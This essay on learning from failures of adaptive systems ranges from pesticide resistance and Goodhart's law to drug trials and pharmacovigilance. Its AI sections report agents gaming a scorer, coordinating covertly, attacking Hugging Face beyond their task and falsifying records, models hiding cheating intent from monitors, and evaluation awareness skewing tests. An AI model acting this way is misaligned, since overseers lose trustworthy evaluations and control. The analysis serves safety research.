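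A flaw that does little harm to each user may still affect very many users. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that a small number of models underlie products in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so one fault can spread through all of them. Using a different company's model gives only partial protection, because separately developed models may process information in similar ways and share weaknesses. A hospital that uses one model to check another's prescriptions may therefore get less protection than it expects. The report adds that there is still little evidence of such correlated failures among AI agents in actual use.

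The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence that AI agents can fail together. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to exploit software flaws when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR, which investigated, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Each agent's test was supposed to be a separate trial, but once the agents could communicate, one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others.

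### How severe an AI failure could be

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. They describe its likelihood as uncertain and its severity as potentially extreme. Some experts think it could lead to human extinction, while others find it implausible. The systems would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and enough access to do damage. Bengio and colleagues concluded from research published before December 2025 that existing systems were not capable enough. They also wrote that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, numerical assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviours.

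Misuse could also cause severe harm. Several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers had not shown that a novice could succeed.

The evidence on hacking is more direct. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) stated that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) then classed Astra at the Critical level of the Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, making it the first model to reach that level. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected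 targets given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of exploiting known flaws. Because its training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

Such flaws are severe because many computers run the same software. If millions of computers run the same browser, an attack that works on one will probably work on most of them until their owners install a fix. A capable hacking model can therefore cause a large failure by exploiting a flaw that many computers share.

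The Critical label refers to Astra's capabilities rather than any harm it has done, and OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. It restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and added monitors that stop suspicious actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that these safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

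OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the surrounding security systems when given very hard or impossible tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56 per cent of tests without its usual safeguards, but Astra never did. This is a large improvement, though OpenAI measured it in its own simulation. Even 100 tests without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of 3 per cent. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which is a reason not to assume that the next version will behave as well.

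### Do small failures give warning?

Research on earlier disasters suggests that large failures usually give warning. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) found that several recent accidents had resulted from many errors, often made long before the emergency. Each error was necessary but could not have caused the disaster alone, so people had many chances to prevent it by catching one. Kroll and colleagues argue that the hazards behind famous disasters were well known beforehand, and that organisations failed to act on them. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had seen damage to its rubber seals on earlier flights, but managers came to treat it as normal. People discounted reports of overdoses from the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed several patients in the 1980s, because they were overconfident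 in its design.

Kroll and colleagues want AI developers to learn from such cases. They reject discussion of existential risk "from AI" because they think it draws attention away from how actual systems fail. But their examples begin with disasters, and investigators who know the outcome can easily pick out the relevant warnings. Before the event, engineers may have seen many others that came to nothing.

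Small failures can also be a poor guide to large ones if the two have different causes. In April 2010 managers visited the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate its crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. That evening the well blew out, killing 11 people. The injury record contained a lot of information about falls and dropped tools but very little about the pressure in the well. The near miss at Davis-Besse, by contrast, was a very good warning because it involved the same valve and the same operators' mistake as the accident at Three Mile Island.

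By this reasoning, an AI system inventing a legal precedent is weak evidence of whether a more capable one would resist control. An agent ignoring the limits of its task is stronger evidence, though Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether the misbehaviour of existing systems foreshadows worse. A future system might behave well until it could resist control successfully, and some researchers argue that its first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct it.

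Even a clear warning may not change what developers do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a model of a race to build AGI to argue that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would have little effect by itself, although many people expect one to persuade rivals to cooperate. In a simplified version of the model, the winner gains *V*, and whoever wins, there is a probability *q* of a disaster in which every competitor loses *D*. Winning is worth *V* − *qD* and losing is worth −*qD*, so the advantage of winning is *V* regardless of *D*. A warning shot raises competitors' estimates of *D* but doesn't change their reason to race.

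It could even speed them up. If a company thinks that its own system would cause a disaster with probability *q*₁ and its rival's with a higher probability *q*₂, the advantage of winning becomes

*V* + (*q*₂ − *q*₁)*D*

which grows with *D*. The paper expects a warning shot to slow the race only if it is severe enough to bring in measures that change the payoffs, such as liability for damage. This conclusion depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy the technology anyway. If the competitors can agree to wait, a higher *D* gives all of them a reason to do so.

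OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack shows that a limited failure can lead at least one company to slow down. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the attack and the early evidence about Astra had added urgency to its work on safeguards. It paused some training for two weeks, held back certain larger runs for longer, and based its new test of Astra on the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the attack. But the attack had exposed faults in OpenAI's own systems, which gave it a reason to act regardless of what its rivals did.

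Developers can also look for warnings instead of waiting for them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists possible warning shots, including an AI system that slowly gathers resources or tries and fails to do something its developers did not want. It also raises the question of whether researchers could stage convincing ones under controlled conditions, much as OpenAI did in its simulation. Reporting rules could make scattered signs easier to recognise. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites European Union rules under which banks and other financial firms add together computer incidents that share a root cause. If AI developers did the same, they would record a flaw that wasted ten minutes for each of a million users as a single failure that wasted about 19 years in total.

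## Objects that adapt to the rules applied to them

Records of past failures are useful only if whatever failed will behave in much the same way next time. Lists of safe practices usually assume that it will. Morone and Woodhouse open their book with four obstacles to trial and error, and none of them concerns an object that changes because people are testing or regulating it. The omission does little harm for objects like an arch, which is just as strong when nobody is inspecting it, or aspirin, which blocks the same enzyme in a trial as it does at home.

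An adaptive object changes its behaviour in response to the tests, rules or treatments people apply to it, and these changes often undo people's control over it. A passive object can also change, but not in response to these controls. Steel, for example, weakens under repeated loading, but it does not weaken most in the places inspectors have decided to skip.

Adaptation can come from selection in a population, when a treatment kills some members and leaves the others to breed. It can also come from people who learn about a policy and change what they do, or from a single system that detects a test and behaves differently during it. A technology may stay the same while its target adapts, as penicillin has since 1945 while the bacteria it is used against have evolved.

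### Insecticides and antibiotics

When people began spraying DDT in the 1940s, nobody knew in detail how it killed insects. Brown (1957), in *Insecticide-resistance and Darwinism*, dates the first discovery of resistant houseflies to 1946, at Arnas in northern Sweden, only two years after DDT was introduced to control houseflies. Resistant flies appeared south of Rome in 1947 and in New York State in 1948.

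A fly population becomes resistant to DDT only if the spray kills some of the flies. A few already carry a gene that lets them break DDT down quickly, and these survive and breed. Brown reports that small doses do not make insects more tolerant of larger ones, and that experimenters who exposed generation after generation to harmless doses never produced a resistant strain. Malaria mosquitoes in northern Nigeria provided further evidence for this explanation. Spraying with another insecticide, dieldrin, began there in 1954, and two years later about 90 per cent of the mosquitoes in the sprayed zone carried two copies of a resistance gene. Investigators also found mosquitoes with one copy in unsprayed areas, at rates of 0.04 per cent in one area and 6 per cent in another. Some of these might have flown in, but Brown concluded that the gene was present before the insecticide was used.

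A short calculation shows how selection affects a record of success. Suppose that 1 insect in 10,000 is resistant, and that each spraying kills 90 per cent of the ordinary insects and none of the resistant ones. If the survivors' offspring take after them, the ratio of resistant to ordinary insects grows tenfold with each generation:

| Spraying | Resistant insects beforehand | Insects killed |
|---|---|---|
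| 1 | 0.01% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 89.9% |
| 3 | 1% | 89.1% |
| 4 | 9% | 81.8% |
| 5 | 50% | 45.0% |
| 6 | 91% | 8.2% |

An official who saw the first three results would expect the sixth spraying to kill about 90 per cent of the insects, but it kills 8 per cent. The rule of three assumes that every trial has the same chance of failing. Here each success makes later failure more likely, because it kills the resistant insects' competitors. Real resistance usually takes longer to develop, about twenty generations according to Brown, or two years for houseflies in most places. He describes the same slow start and steep later rise.

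Georghiou (1986), in *The Magnitude of the Resistance Problem*, counted the species of insects and mites resistant to at least one pesticide. There were 14 in 1948, 224 in 1969, 364 in 1976 and 447 in 1984. He thought the true number was higher, because only a few laboratories were monitoring resistance. By December 2024 the count had reached 634, according to *Symbiont-mediated mechanisms of insecticide resistance in insects*. Resistance also damaged the campaign to eradicate malaria. In one part of Guatemala, DDT could kill nearly all the mosquitoes of the main local species in 1959 but only 5 per cent in 1980.

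Chemists kept developing new insecticides, but *Introduction to Resistance*, by the industry committee IRAC, reports that resistance to each new class appeared some 2 to 20 years after its introduction. This pattern is known as the "pesticide treadmill". Resistance to an old insecticide can also carry over to a new one. Georghiou describes a gene that helps insects survive both DDT and the pyrethroids, a much later class. He feared that pyrethroids would have a shorter useful life in countries that had switched to them directly from DDT.

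Scientists had warning of resistance to penicillin before the drug was in general use. In 1940, Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain identified a bacterial enzyme that destroys penicillin, three years before the drug became available in the United States (Orsini, Spagnolo and Martini, 2026, *The Silent Pandemic*). In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945), Fleming warned that people who took too little of the drug would make their microbes resistant. He imagined a man who treats his own sore throat with a weak dose and infects his wife, who dies of pneumonia because penicillin no longer works on the bacteria.

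The bacteriologist Mary Barber soon recorded real cases of resistance at Hammersmith Hospital in London. Among the staphylococci she tested, the share that resisted penicillin rose from 12.5 per cent in April 1946 to 38 per cent in June 1947, and to 59 per cent in 1948. Fleming advised patients to use enough penicillin, while Barber campaigned for doctors to prescribe less. These recommendations are compatible, since patients who need the drug can take a full dose while others go without it. In 2023, one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections worldwide was resistant to antibiotic treatment, according to PAHO's *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025). That estimate is uncertain because 48 per cent of countries reported no data.

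### People who respond to policies and labels

People can adapt faster than insects because they do not need a new generation to do it, and they can respond to a rule before it takes effect. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised governments for predicting the effects of new policies with statistical models fitted to past data. Those data show how people behaved under the old policy. When the policy changes, people revise their plans, and the relationships in the model change too. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, implies that a model can forecast well for years under one policy and still be useless for judging another.

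The usual example is the link between inflation and unemployment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unemployment rate in per cent is

*u* = 6 − ½(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that workers and employers expected when they agreed on wages. As long as everyone expects 2 per cent, a year with 4 per cent inflation will have 5 per cent unemployment. A government that studies the record might decide to keep inflation at 4 per cent in order to keep unemployment at 5. Once people expect 4 per cent, however, unemployment returns to 6 and the country is left with higher inflation. The old figures were accurate, but they depended on nobody trying to exploit them.

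Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had made a similar point in 1975. Several central banks had begun to target the quantity of money because it seemed to have a stable relationship with the rest of the economy. Goodhart's law holds that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart (2018) recalls that he meant this as a humorous, throwaway line. He accepts that the oil shock and the property boom of the early 1970s would have weakened the relationships somewhat anyway, but he found it remarkable that the worst breakdowns seemed to involve the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

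This comparison is better evidence than the breakdowns alone, but chance could explain part of it. If officials choose the measure that has looked steadiest, some of that steadiness was probably luck, and the measure will look worse later even if nobody reacts to the target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several ways in which heavy reliance on a metric can fail. One is selecting for luck, which also happens with passive objects. Another requires an opponent who exploits the metric to reach his own goals.

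The philosopher Ian Hacking called a category an "interactive kind" if the people in it can learn how others classify them and change as a result, so that the original description no longer fits. A quark, by contrast, is unaffected by how physicists classify it. One of his examples was multiple personality, which American psychiatrists began to diagnose more often around 1970. Patients at first had two or three personalities, but within about a decade the average was 17. Hacking thought that unhappy people had learned from doctors and the media what the condition looked like, and that their symptoms then became more extreme. Some psychiatrists replied that doctors had become better at recognising it. On Hacking's account, a description that was accurate in 1970 would have misled a doctor in 1980, partly because so many people had heard of it.

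### Machines that recognise a test

Engineers can design a machine to behave differently when it is being inspected. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test, but on the road the cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed the excess emissions, however many cars passed. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving cars with measuring equipment on board.

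Frontier AI systems can become adaptive without anyone intending it. During training, software scores a model's answers and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training removes only the kinds of misbehaviour that the scoring catches, much as DDT removes only the flies it can kill. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 tasks and the developer's monitor catches 90 of the cases. If training against the monitor eliminated all 90, the model would be much better, but the monitor would detect no misbehaviour even though 10 cases remained. The monitor would also detect none if training eliminated only half of the 90 and turned the other half into forms it could not detect.

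In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever it wrote in its reasoning that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. The model often continued to cheat but stopped stating its intention.

Users adapt as well. When a developer blocks one way of getting harmful answers, people who want them try others and share what works. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its testers had found ways past the safeguards of every system they had examined. But the time experts needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Developers can therefore make safeguards much harder to defeat, though a record of blocked requests covers only the methods people have tried so far.

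A released AI model can behave differently in tests than in real use, as Volkswagen's software did, even though its parameters normally stay fixed until the developer updates it. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a paper on training two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction. The models learned to consider written rules against such actions before doing anything else. In 26 sets of tests that differed from the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning,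 so they could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests. In an experimental training run, evaluation awareness, meaning recognition of being tested, rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent.

These percentages are an imperfect measure, because a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, or mention them without acting differently. The problem seems to be growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observed that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

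How much this distorts a test depends on how often the model recognises one. In the worst case, a model recognises a share *a* of its tests and never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves in a fraction *f* of all the tests, its rate of misbehaviour when it does not recognise a test is

*f* / (1 − *a*)

If a model recognises 2 per cent of its tests and never fails those, its failure rate on the remaining tests is only about 2 per cent higher than the measured rate. If it recognises 20.6 per cent, the rate is 26 per cent higher, and if it recognises 99 per cent, the rate is a hundred times as high. Recognition also makes a record without failures weaker evidence of safety. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure would normally limit the failure rate to about 1 in 1,000. If the model recognised 99 per cent of them, only about 30 tests were informative, and the limit is 1 in 10. OpenAI's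 finding that GPT-6 Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems in a simulation would be stronger evidence if testers could show that the model took the simulation to be real.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to work out how a test would score them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices for METR and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software using a specified flaw. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, because the flaw did not allow a break-in. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and while doing so they discovered one another and started the message board they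 later used to coordinate the attack.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not implemented any such check, so the agents could have cheated by submitting the answers they had. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to mislead the scorer or alter the records it would read. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Wijk and colleagues think the attack was mainly meant to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. Some agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, but joined in anyway.

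Earlier training may have given the agents a tendency to pursue high scores, but their specific plans came from what they had read and concluded about this particular test. They also learned as a group, unlike insects, which pass on no information about a spray that kills them. Agents that expected the scorer to disqualify them sometimes ran experiments that risked failing their own task, because the results would help the others.

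Tampering with records also makes failures harder to investigate. Engineers investigating a collapsed bridge do not have this problem, because girders cannot alter the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found some falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, though all the falsification they saw was small in scale.

The investigation had other limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though the investigators state that the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. The circumstances were also unusual, because many of the agents had impossible tasks and some ran on an internal model that OpenAI described as highly persistent. The incident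 shows that agents can adapt to a test they have only imagined, but it leaves open how often they would do so when they could complete their tasks honestly.

### Managing adaptation without a full theory

People have managed some adaptive objects for decades without being able to predict them. Influenza viruses change so quickly that last year's vaccine may protect poorly this year. Laboratories around the world collect samples, and twice a year the World Health Organization recommends strains for the next vaccine, once for each hemisphere. Manufacturers need about six months to produce the vaccine, and by then other strains may be spreading. American estimates of its effectiveness range from 19 per cent in the winter of 2014–15 to 60 per cent in 2010–11. A poor match makes the flu season worse, but health officials can try again the next year.

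Pest controllers also have methods for slowing resistance. *A proof-of-concept experimental-theoretical model to predict pesticide resistance evolution* traces the advice to use insecticides in mixtures or in rotation to modelling work that began in the 1960s. Mixtures help because few insects resist both chemicals. If 1 insect in 10,000 resists one chemical and 1 in 10,000 resists another, only 1 in 100 million will resist both, provided the two kinds of resistance are independent. Brown found that DDT-resistant malaria mosquitoes were still fully vulnerable to dieldrin, so resistance to those two chemicals was independent. Resistance to DDT and resistance to pyrethroids are not independent where insects carry the gene that protects against both.

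Pest controllers therefore need some knowledge of how resistance works, but perhaps not a full theory. *Insecticide Resistance and Management Strategies in Urban Ecosystems* calls a complete understanding of the mechanisms essential for designing more sustainable strategies. An entomologist doesn't need to know why insects survive one chemical to test whether they also survive another, so this seems too strict. At Hammersmith Hospital, Barber tried out policies to limit the spread of resistance, which Orsini and colleagues judge extremely effective in controlling resistant staphylococcal infections.

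These methods work only if somebody monitors the target and has a replacement ready when the current treatment begins to fail. The target must also adapt slowly enough for people to respond, and the failures in the meantime must be tolerable. Vaccine makers can meet these requirements because the virus usually changes slowly enough for them to prepare for each season. Malaria officials found them harder to meet, and by 1984 Georghiou was describing pyrethroids as the last option against mosquitoes that already resisted the older chemicals.

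AI developers can copy parts of this approach by keeping some tests out of training, replacing tests regularly, and comparing the results with records of real use, as the researchers in West Virginia did with cars. They also have an advantage over farmers and doctors, because they control how a model changes and can keep an exact copy of each version for later study.

Changing the tests may help less with AI models than changing the insecticide does with mosquitoes. A mosquito population cannot prepare for an insecticide it has never encountered, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident prepared for a check that nobody had carried out, based on a paper they had read. A model that has learned what tests tend to have in common may recognise a new one the first time it appears. To prevent this, testers would have to find out which features of a situation the model treats as signs of a test,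 which would require at least a partial theory of how the model works.

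## Drug trials and monitoring after approval

Bloodletting met most of the conditions that let people learn by trial and error. Doctors repeated one simple operation on many patients, each mistake hurt only one patient, and the outcome was usually clear within weeks. Doctors still harmed patients this way for centuries, because they bled nearly everyone with certain illnesses and so had no untreated patients to compare them with. Suppose 80 of every 100 patients with a fever would recover untreated, and bleeding cuts this to 70. The doctor credits bleeding for the 70 recoveries and blames the fever for the 30 deaths. He could discover the ten extra deaths only by comparing his patients with similar patients who weren't bled.

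### Pierre Louis counts his patients

In early nineteenth-century Paris, François Broussais taught that all fevers came from inflamed organs, and he treated them by putting leeches on the skin nearby. France imported 42 million leeches in 1833. The physician Pierre Louis doubted the theory and went back to his case records. In the James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy*, Alfredo Morabia describes how Louis selected 77 patients who had been healthy until they caught the same well-defined form of pneumonia.

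Doctors had bled all 77 patients, so Louis compared those first bled on days one to four of the illness with those first bled on days five to nine. The illness was about three days shorter in the early group. But a review from the period, *An Essay on Clinical Instruction*, gives the deaths as 18 of the 41 bled early (44 per cent) and 9 of the 36 bled late (25 per cent). Louis called this result "startling and apparently absurd".

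The comparison was unfair because a patient first bled on the seventh day had already survived six days of pneumonia, while anyone who died quickly could only be in the early group. Louis saw that this might favour late bleeding and checked whether the early patients had worse symptoms, but found no difference. He also noted that more of the patients bled on the first day were over fifty. Morabia puts the *p*-value at 0.07, so if the timing made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in fourteen.

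Louis still recommended bleeding for severe inflammation of an important organ. All the patients in his figures had been bled, so the figures could not show whether bleeding was better than not bleeding. The influence of his figures is also uncertain, since Broussais's theories had already lost support when Louis published his book in 1835.

Alexander Lesassier Hamilton, an army surgeon, had described the missing comparison in a Latin thesis in 1816. Milne and Chalmers (2015) recount in *Alexander Lesassier Hamilton's 1816 report of a controlled trial of bloodletting* that 366 sick soldiers were assigned in rotation to three surgeons, only one of whom used bleeding. Hamilton wrote that this surgeon lost 35 patients and the other two lost six in total, or roughly 29 per cent against 2.5 per cent. The James Lind Library acknowledges that he may have made the trial up.

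Decades later, doctors were still arguing about whether bleeding helped patients with pneumonia. In the *Abstract of the Proceedings of the Buffalo Medical Association*, one American physician pointed out that patients with uncomplicated pneumonia rarely die, whatever treatment they get and even if they get none, so their recovery after bleeding does not prove that bleeding helped. A colleague accepted the principle but denied that severe pneumonia tends to get better by itself. They could have settled the question only by counting how many untreated patients recovered.

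### How trials take the place of a theory

Louis believed that if doctors took 500 patients "indiscriminately" for each treatment, the two groups would be alike. Random allocation makes this dependable. If a coin decides who gets the drug, neither the doctor's hopes nor the patient's condition can influence the choice, and any remaining difference between the groups is due to chance. The size of that difference is predictable. If a share *q* of patients have some characteristic, the gap between two groups of *n* patients has a standard deviation of

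√(2*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*)

If 30 per cent of patients are over fifty, the proportion over fifty typically differs between two randomly assigned groups by about 10 percentage points when each group has 40 patients, and by about 2 points when each has 1,000. Differences in characteristics that nobody has measured or thought of also shrink as the groups grow. An experimenter without a theory can therefore use randomisation without knowing which characteristics matter.

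Randomisation does not make the first dose safe, so developers approach it in steps. They find the highest dose that does no visible harm to animals, convert it for human body size, and usually start at a tenth of that or less. A phase 1 trial then gives rising doses to between 20 and 100 people. Many cancer trials use a simple rule. Three patients receive a dose, and if none has a serious reaction the next three get a higher one. If one does, three more patients try the same dose, and the trial goes higher only if all three are well. If each patient has a probability *p* of a serious reaction, the chance of moving up is

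(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)⁵

A dose that seriously harms one patient in ten passes 91 per cent of the time, and a dose that seriously harms half of patients passes 17 per cent of the time. The rule therefore catches very dangerous doses fairly well while exposing only a few people to them.

Even a low starting dose can cause serious harm if animals respond to the drug differently from people. In London in 2006, six volunteers received the antibody TGN1412 at about one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. All six had organ failure within a day, though they survived. The investigators had dosed them only minutes apart, too soon to see how the first volunteer reacted before giving the drug to the others. Investigators now usually wait longer between dosing the first few people.

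In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take the drug, and investigators look for signs that it works and for the best dose. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, typically in 300 to 3,000 patients. According to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, the FDA has generally wanted at least two adequate and well-controlled trials before approval, though its faster pathways often accept fewer and shorter ones. The Hospitalist reports that most of the trials that support approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If none of 1,000 patients has a given reaction, the rule of three implies that its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 333. A six-month trial also can't detect effects that first appear in the second year.

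An independent committee usually examines the results while a large trial is under way and can stop it. The committee needs a rule agreed in advance, because each additional check raises the risk of mistaking chance for a real effect. If its members check five times and stop whenever the result passes the usual 5 per cent test, they will declare an effect for about 14 per cent of useless drugs. Most rules therefore require much stronger evidence to stop early for benefit. Committees often act on weaker evidence of harm, since continuing would expose more patients to it.

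### Whether trials need mechanisms

In the 1980s cardiologists knew that people with many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of the drugs with a placebo and ended treatment with them early. In about ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on placebo. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* repeats an estimate that drugs of this class killed about 50,000 Americans a year in the 1980s. It adds that an early trial with nine deaths on the drug and one on placebo never appeared in print.

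The philosopher Jeremy Howick uses cases like this to argue that good comparative trials can establish that a treatment works even when there is no evidence about its mechanism. Plausible mechanisms have often misled doctors, and people relied on aspirin and general anaesthetics without knowing how they worked. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson had argued in 2007 that medicine normally needs evidence of mechanism as well as statistical evidence, because a statistical association may be due to chance or to some unnoticed difference between groups.

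A deliberately absurd trial supports their worry. In 2001 Leonard Leibovici reported that he had taken the records of 3,393 patients with bloodstream infections, divided them at random into two groups, and had someone pray for one group four to ten years after their illness. The patients in that group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, and both differences were statistically significant. Hardly anyone concluded that prayer changes the past, because people knew enough about causes to rule that out.

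Defenders of Russo and Williamson say that doctors need evidence only that some mechanism exists, not evidence of how it works. On this reading, aspirin is not a counterexample. But a large, repeated trial is some evidence that a mechanism exists, so on this reading defenders and critics disagree less about practice than they seem to. For a technology without an explanatory theory, the useful conclusion is only that trials can establish an average effect in the people who took part.

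Applying the result to other people is harder. The philosopher Daniel Steel describes a circle in such reasoning. To know whether mice are a good guide to humans, a researcher seems to need to know already how the substance acts in humans, and then she would not need the mice. Steel proposes comparing only the steps in the mechanism where the two species are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a mould poison, readily causes liver cancer in rats but rarely in mice. Researchers found that human livers process it more as rat livers do, so they could choose the better animal while knowing only part of the mechanism. Someone who knows nothing about the mechanism cannot tell which steps to compare.

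The same problem arises when trial subjects differ from ordinary patients. The trials of rofecoxib, an arthritis drug, mostly excluded people with heart disease, stroke or kidney disease. But *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* found that 68.8 per cent of Western Australians aged 65 and over who took arthritis medicines in 2000 also took medicines for heart and circulatory disease.

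### Watching drugs in ordinary use

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines after approval. Many countries set up national systems for it after thalidomide. Doctors and patients send in reports of suspected reactions, and analysts search them for signals, meaning patterns that deserve investigation. A common measure, the proportional reporting ratio, is

(*a* / *n*) / (*c* / *m*)

where *a* of the *n* reports about one drug mention a given reaction, and *c* of the *m* reports about all other drugs mention it. If liver failure appears in 30 of 1,000 reports about a new drug and in 1 per cent of reports about the others, the ratio is 3, which would usually prompt a closer look.

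The ratio compares reports rather than patients because the reports don't show how many people took the drug without trouble. If a newspaper story prompts doctors to report twice as many cases of liver failure, the ratio rises to almost 6 even though the drug is no more dangerous. Missing reports are probably a larger problem. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that over 90 per cent of serious reactions go unreported.

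Regulators can also order studies. The FDA required at least one study for 97 of 110 new drugs it approved from 2009 to 2012, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. Such studies may lack a comparison group, which was also the bloodletters' mistake. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* examined 24 studies that followed only patients on a new drug, and reports that they cannot support comparative conclusions about safety.

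Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety, new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and official safety communications. They found 123 such events, only three of them withdrawals, affecting 71 drugs (32 per cent). A drug's first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Events were about 2.2 times as frequent for drugs with accelerated approval as for other drugs, and about 1.9 times as frequent for drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline as for other drugs.

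A warning may let doctors keep using a drug with more care, so this figure does not mean that a third of new drugs were unacceptably dangerous. The share also depends on which safety actions are counted. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* gives 69 per cent for 52 cancer drugs, but that counts ordinary new label warnings, and only six of the drugs received a boxed warning. By either count, the trials before approval had missed a good deal that doctors needed to know.

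Withdrawals take longer. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched regulators' records, reference books and journals for prescription medicines withdrawn because of side effects, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. For each medicine, they looked up the dates of its launch, the first published report of the reaction and the first withdrawal in any country.

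| Median interval | All 462 medicines | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The newer medicines look better partly because the list leaves out slow cases from recent decades. A medicine launched in 2005, for example, could appear on it only if some country withdrew it within about nine years. Onakpoya and colleagues found that the delay between report and withdrawal did not consistently shorten among medicines launched after 1960. Countries also disagreed about which medicines to withdraw. Only 43 medicines left the market worldwide, while 179 left it in just one country, and African countries withdrew fewer than countries on other continents.

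For 71 per cent of the medicines, the best evidence before withdrawal consisted of case reports. That share fell from 85 per cent for medicines launched in the 1950s to 35 per cent for those launched from 2000 to 2008. Case reports can be enough to identify a rare and striking injury, but they would seldom reveal a harm like rofecoxib's, which was an increase in heart attacks.

### Rofecoxib

Merck began selling rofecoxib as Vioxx in May 1999. It was one of the drugs designed to block only COX-2 and so spare the stomach. Merck's VIGOR trial, which *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* describes, gave 8,076 arthritis patients either rofecoxib or the older painkiller naproxen. Rofecoxib roughly halved the number of serious stomach injuries, as its designers had predicted. But 0.5 per cent of the patients taking it had heart attacks, against 0.1 per cent of those taking naproxen, according to *Can Electronic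 Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

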